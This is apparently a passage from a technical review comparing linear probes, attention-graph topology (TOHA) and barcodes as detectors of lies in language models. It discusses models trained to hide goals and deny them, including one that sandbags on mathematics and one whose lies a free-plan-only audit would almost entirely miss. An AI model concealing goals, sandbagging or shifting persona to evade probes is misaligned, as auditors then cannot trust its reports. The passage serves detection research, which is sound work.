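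The harder test used eight models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. The team compared false denials with true denials of goals the models didn't have, so the text alone could not reveal the lie. For five models, the AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. For two that concealed a belief about the user's gender, it was 81% and 83%. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on models of this kind, so the broader training data seem to have helped. But asking the model whether it had responded truthfully, and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", worked equally well. The median AUROC was 91.3% with this method and 90.8% with the team's most flexible probe.

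The lowest score, 63%, was for a model trained to sandbag on mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie. The score rose to 93% when the context included an example of the sandbagging. The increase fits their explanation, but the example also made the denial contradict the transcript, and the probe had learned to detect such contradictions.

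Another model promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers but not to users on a free plan. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. An auditor who used the probe only on the free plan would therefore have missed nearly every false denial. The team suggests that the model adopts a different persona for free users, one that doesn't believe it has the goal.

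A barcode could in principle avoid one of these failures. A probe's AUROC falls below 0.5 when lies and honest answers swap sides, but if lies always formed a wider cloud than honest answers, a barcode would show that difference whichever side they were on. However, topological signals can also reverse, as the barcode differences did between models in the sandbagging experiment.

### Changing the definition of truth

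A probe's classifications also depend on how researchers label statements that are neither true nor false. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to separate true statements from all others in sixteen models. They then relabelled one group of the other statements as true, refitted the probes, and counted how many classifications changed.

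Relabelling statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", changed 4.8% of verdicts for cities, 12.2% for medical treatments and 40.6% for word definitions. Relabelling statements from well-known fiction changed fewer than 10% of verdicts in each subject. The team concludes that unfamiliar content disturbs a model's representation of truth more than familiar fiction does.

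The size of the relabelled group probably contributed to the highest figure. The word-definition data had 3,500 invented statements and 2,469 true ones, so invented statements made up most of the new "true" class. For cities and medicine, true statements remained the majority. Group size can't be the only cause, because medicine had proportionally fewer invented statements than cities but more changed verdicts.

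Topological analysis doesn't remove this dependence on labels. The hidden states stayed the same throughout the experiment, so the barcode of the entire cloud would not have changed, but it would not have shown which statements were true. A barcode of the "true" class would have changed once that class included the invented statements.

### Cost, labels and causal tests

The methods also differ in what they require and in what researchers can do with them.

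| | Linear probe | TOHA | Barcodes of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One hidden state | Attention maps from up to ten heads | Hundreds or thousands of hidden states |
| Work after the model has run | One weighted sum | One spanning forest per head | About 37 seconds for 4,096 points |
| Labels in these studies | 100 to about 150,000 | About 50 to 100, or none with copying heads | Labelled groups from both conditions |
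| Can score one answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Possible causal test | Shift the hidden state along the direction | Disable the chosen heads | No single direction to shift |

A linear probe takes the least computation to run because the model has already computed the hidden state. Hollinsworth and colleagues add a follow-up question and compare the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No", which takes slightly more computation but far less than having another large model read the transcript. TOHA took about a seventh as long as a method that generates one extra answer, but it needs the full attention maps, which many fast implementations of attention never store.

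TOHA's main advantage is that it needs fewer labelled examples. Its performance held up with 50, whereas the probes in *Telling FIBS* were still improving at about 153,000. Researchers can reuse the *Telling FIBS* examples for other models, because the labels depend only on the transcripts, but they have to train a separate probe for each one.

Another scientific advantage of probes is that their directions allow a causal test. Marks and Tegmark shifted a small group of hidden states along a truth direction and caused the model to treat false statements as true and true statements as false. This is evidence that the model uses the direction.

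Such tests can fail, as one did when Zolfaghari added the honesty direction to the hidden states of the models trained on correct answers and counted incorrect replies. For Llama-3.1-8B, a shift one way along the direction raised the error rate from 53% to 80%, and an equal shift the other way raised it to 78%. If the direction controlled honesty, the two shifts should have had opposite effects. Many of the resulting replies that Zolfaghari inspected were repeated fragments instead of sentences, so the shifts had probably just damaged the text.

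A barcode doesn't provide an equivalent direction, because many different clouds have the same barcode. The death of a 0-bar equals the distance between two particular points, so a program can move those points to lengthen or shorten the bar. But in a cloud of many prompts, the two points belong to different prompts, and it isn't clear how changing the distance between them should affect either reply. TOHA is easier to test, because researchers could disable the heads it selects and check whether the model hallucinates more, though this would test the role of the heads rather than the shape of their graphs.

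### Whether nonlinear truth would require topology

A common argument for topological methods is that models may represent truth or deception nonlinearly, which linear probes would miss. Fay and colleagues put this cautiously, writing that linear methods can overlook nonlinear and global structure. The argument depends on several claims, some better supported than others.

Some concepts have nonlinear representations. In Mistral, for example, month names formed a loop. A single direction can't preserve the cyclical order of the months, in which December is next to January.

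There is much less evidence that truth or lying is such a concept. In Moustafa and colleagues' experiment, linear probes fitted to each kind of lie had AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 at the deeper layer. The lowest value was for wrong answers to hazardous science questions, and Cooney and colleagues found many disputed labels in a dataset of such lies. When probes trained on one dataset fail on another, that doesn't imply nonlinearity either. A probe with an AUROC of 0.13 would reach 0.87 if its scores were reversed, so its direction separates the two groups well but in the wrong order.

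If linear probes miss important nonlinear structure, more flexible classifiers should do better on the same hidden states. Moustafa and colleagues' quadratic probe had a lower average AUROC than their linear probe in Mistral (0.42 against 0.47) but a higher one in Gemma-2-27B (0.54 against 0.49). In *Telling FIBS*, linear probes and small neural networks used hidden states from the same token and layers. On most of the larger models, all four kinds of probe were within 0.05 of each other on SHADE-Arena. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.89 and the small neural network 0.94. Probes that can use nonlinear structure may therefore do better in some models.

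Two other probes reached 0.98 on Kimi K3, but they also read more tokens, so nonlinearity may not explain their lead. One of them is particularly relevant to topology because it partly measures the shape of a token cloud. It compresses the hidden states of the tokens it reads, then uses their average and covariance. But it works on single replies, keeps the cloud's position and doesn't require a barcode.

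Barcodes may not distinguish true statements from false ones even when the classes differ in a clearly nonlinear way. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Any linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5 because each class is symmetric about the origin. Comparing the barcodes doesn't help either, because each class is a pair of points 2√2 apart and the two barcodes are therefore identical. A quadratic probe could separate the classes perfectly, since the product of the two coordinates is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones.

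The ring shows the opposite problem. Its barcode differs from the cluster's, but distance from the centre is enough to separate the two. Nonlinearity is therefore a reason to try nonlinear classifiers, and topology is only one of the options. To show that topology is necessary, researchers would need to find lies that barcode features detect but linear probes, quadratic probes, small neural networks and simple distance measurements all miss, given the same labels and hidden states.
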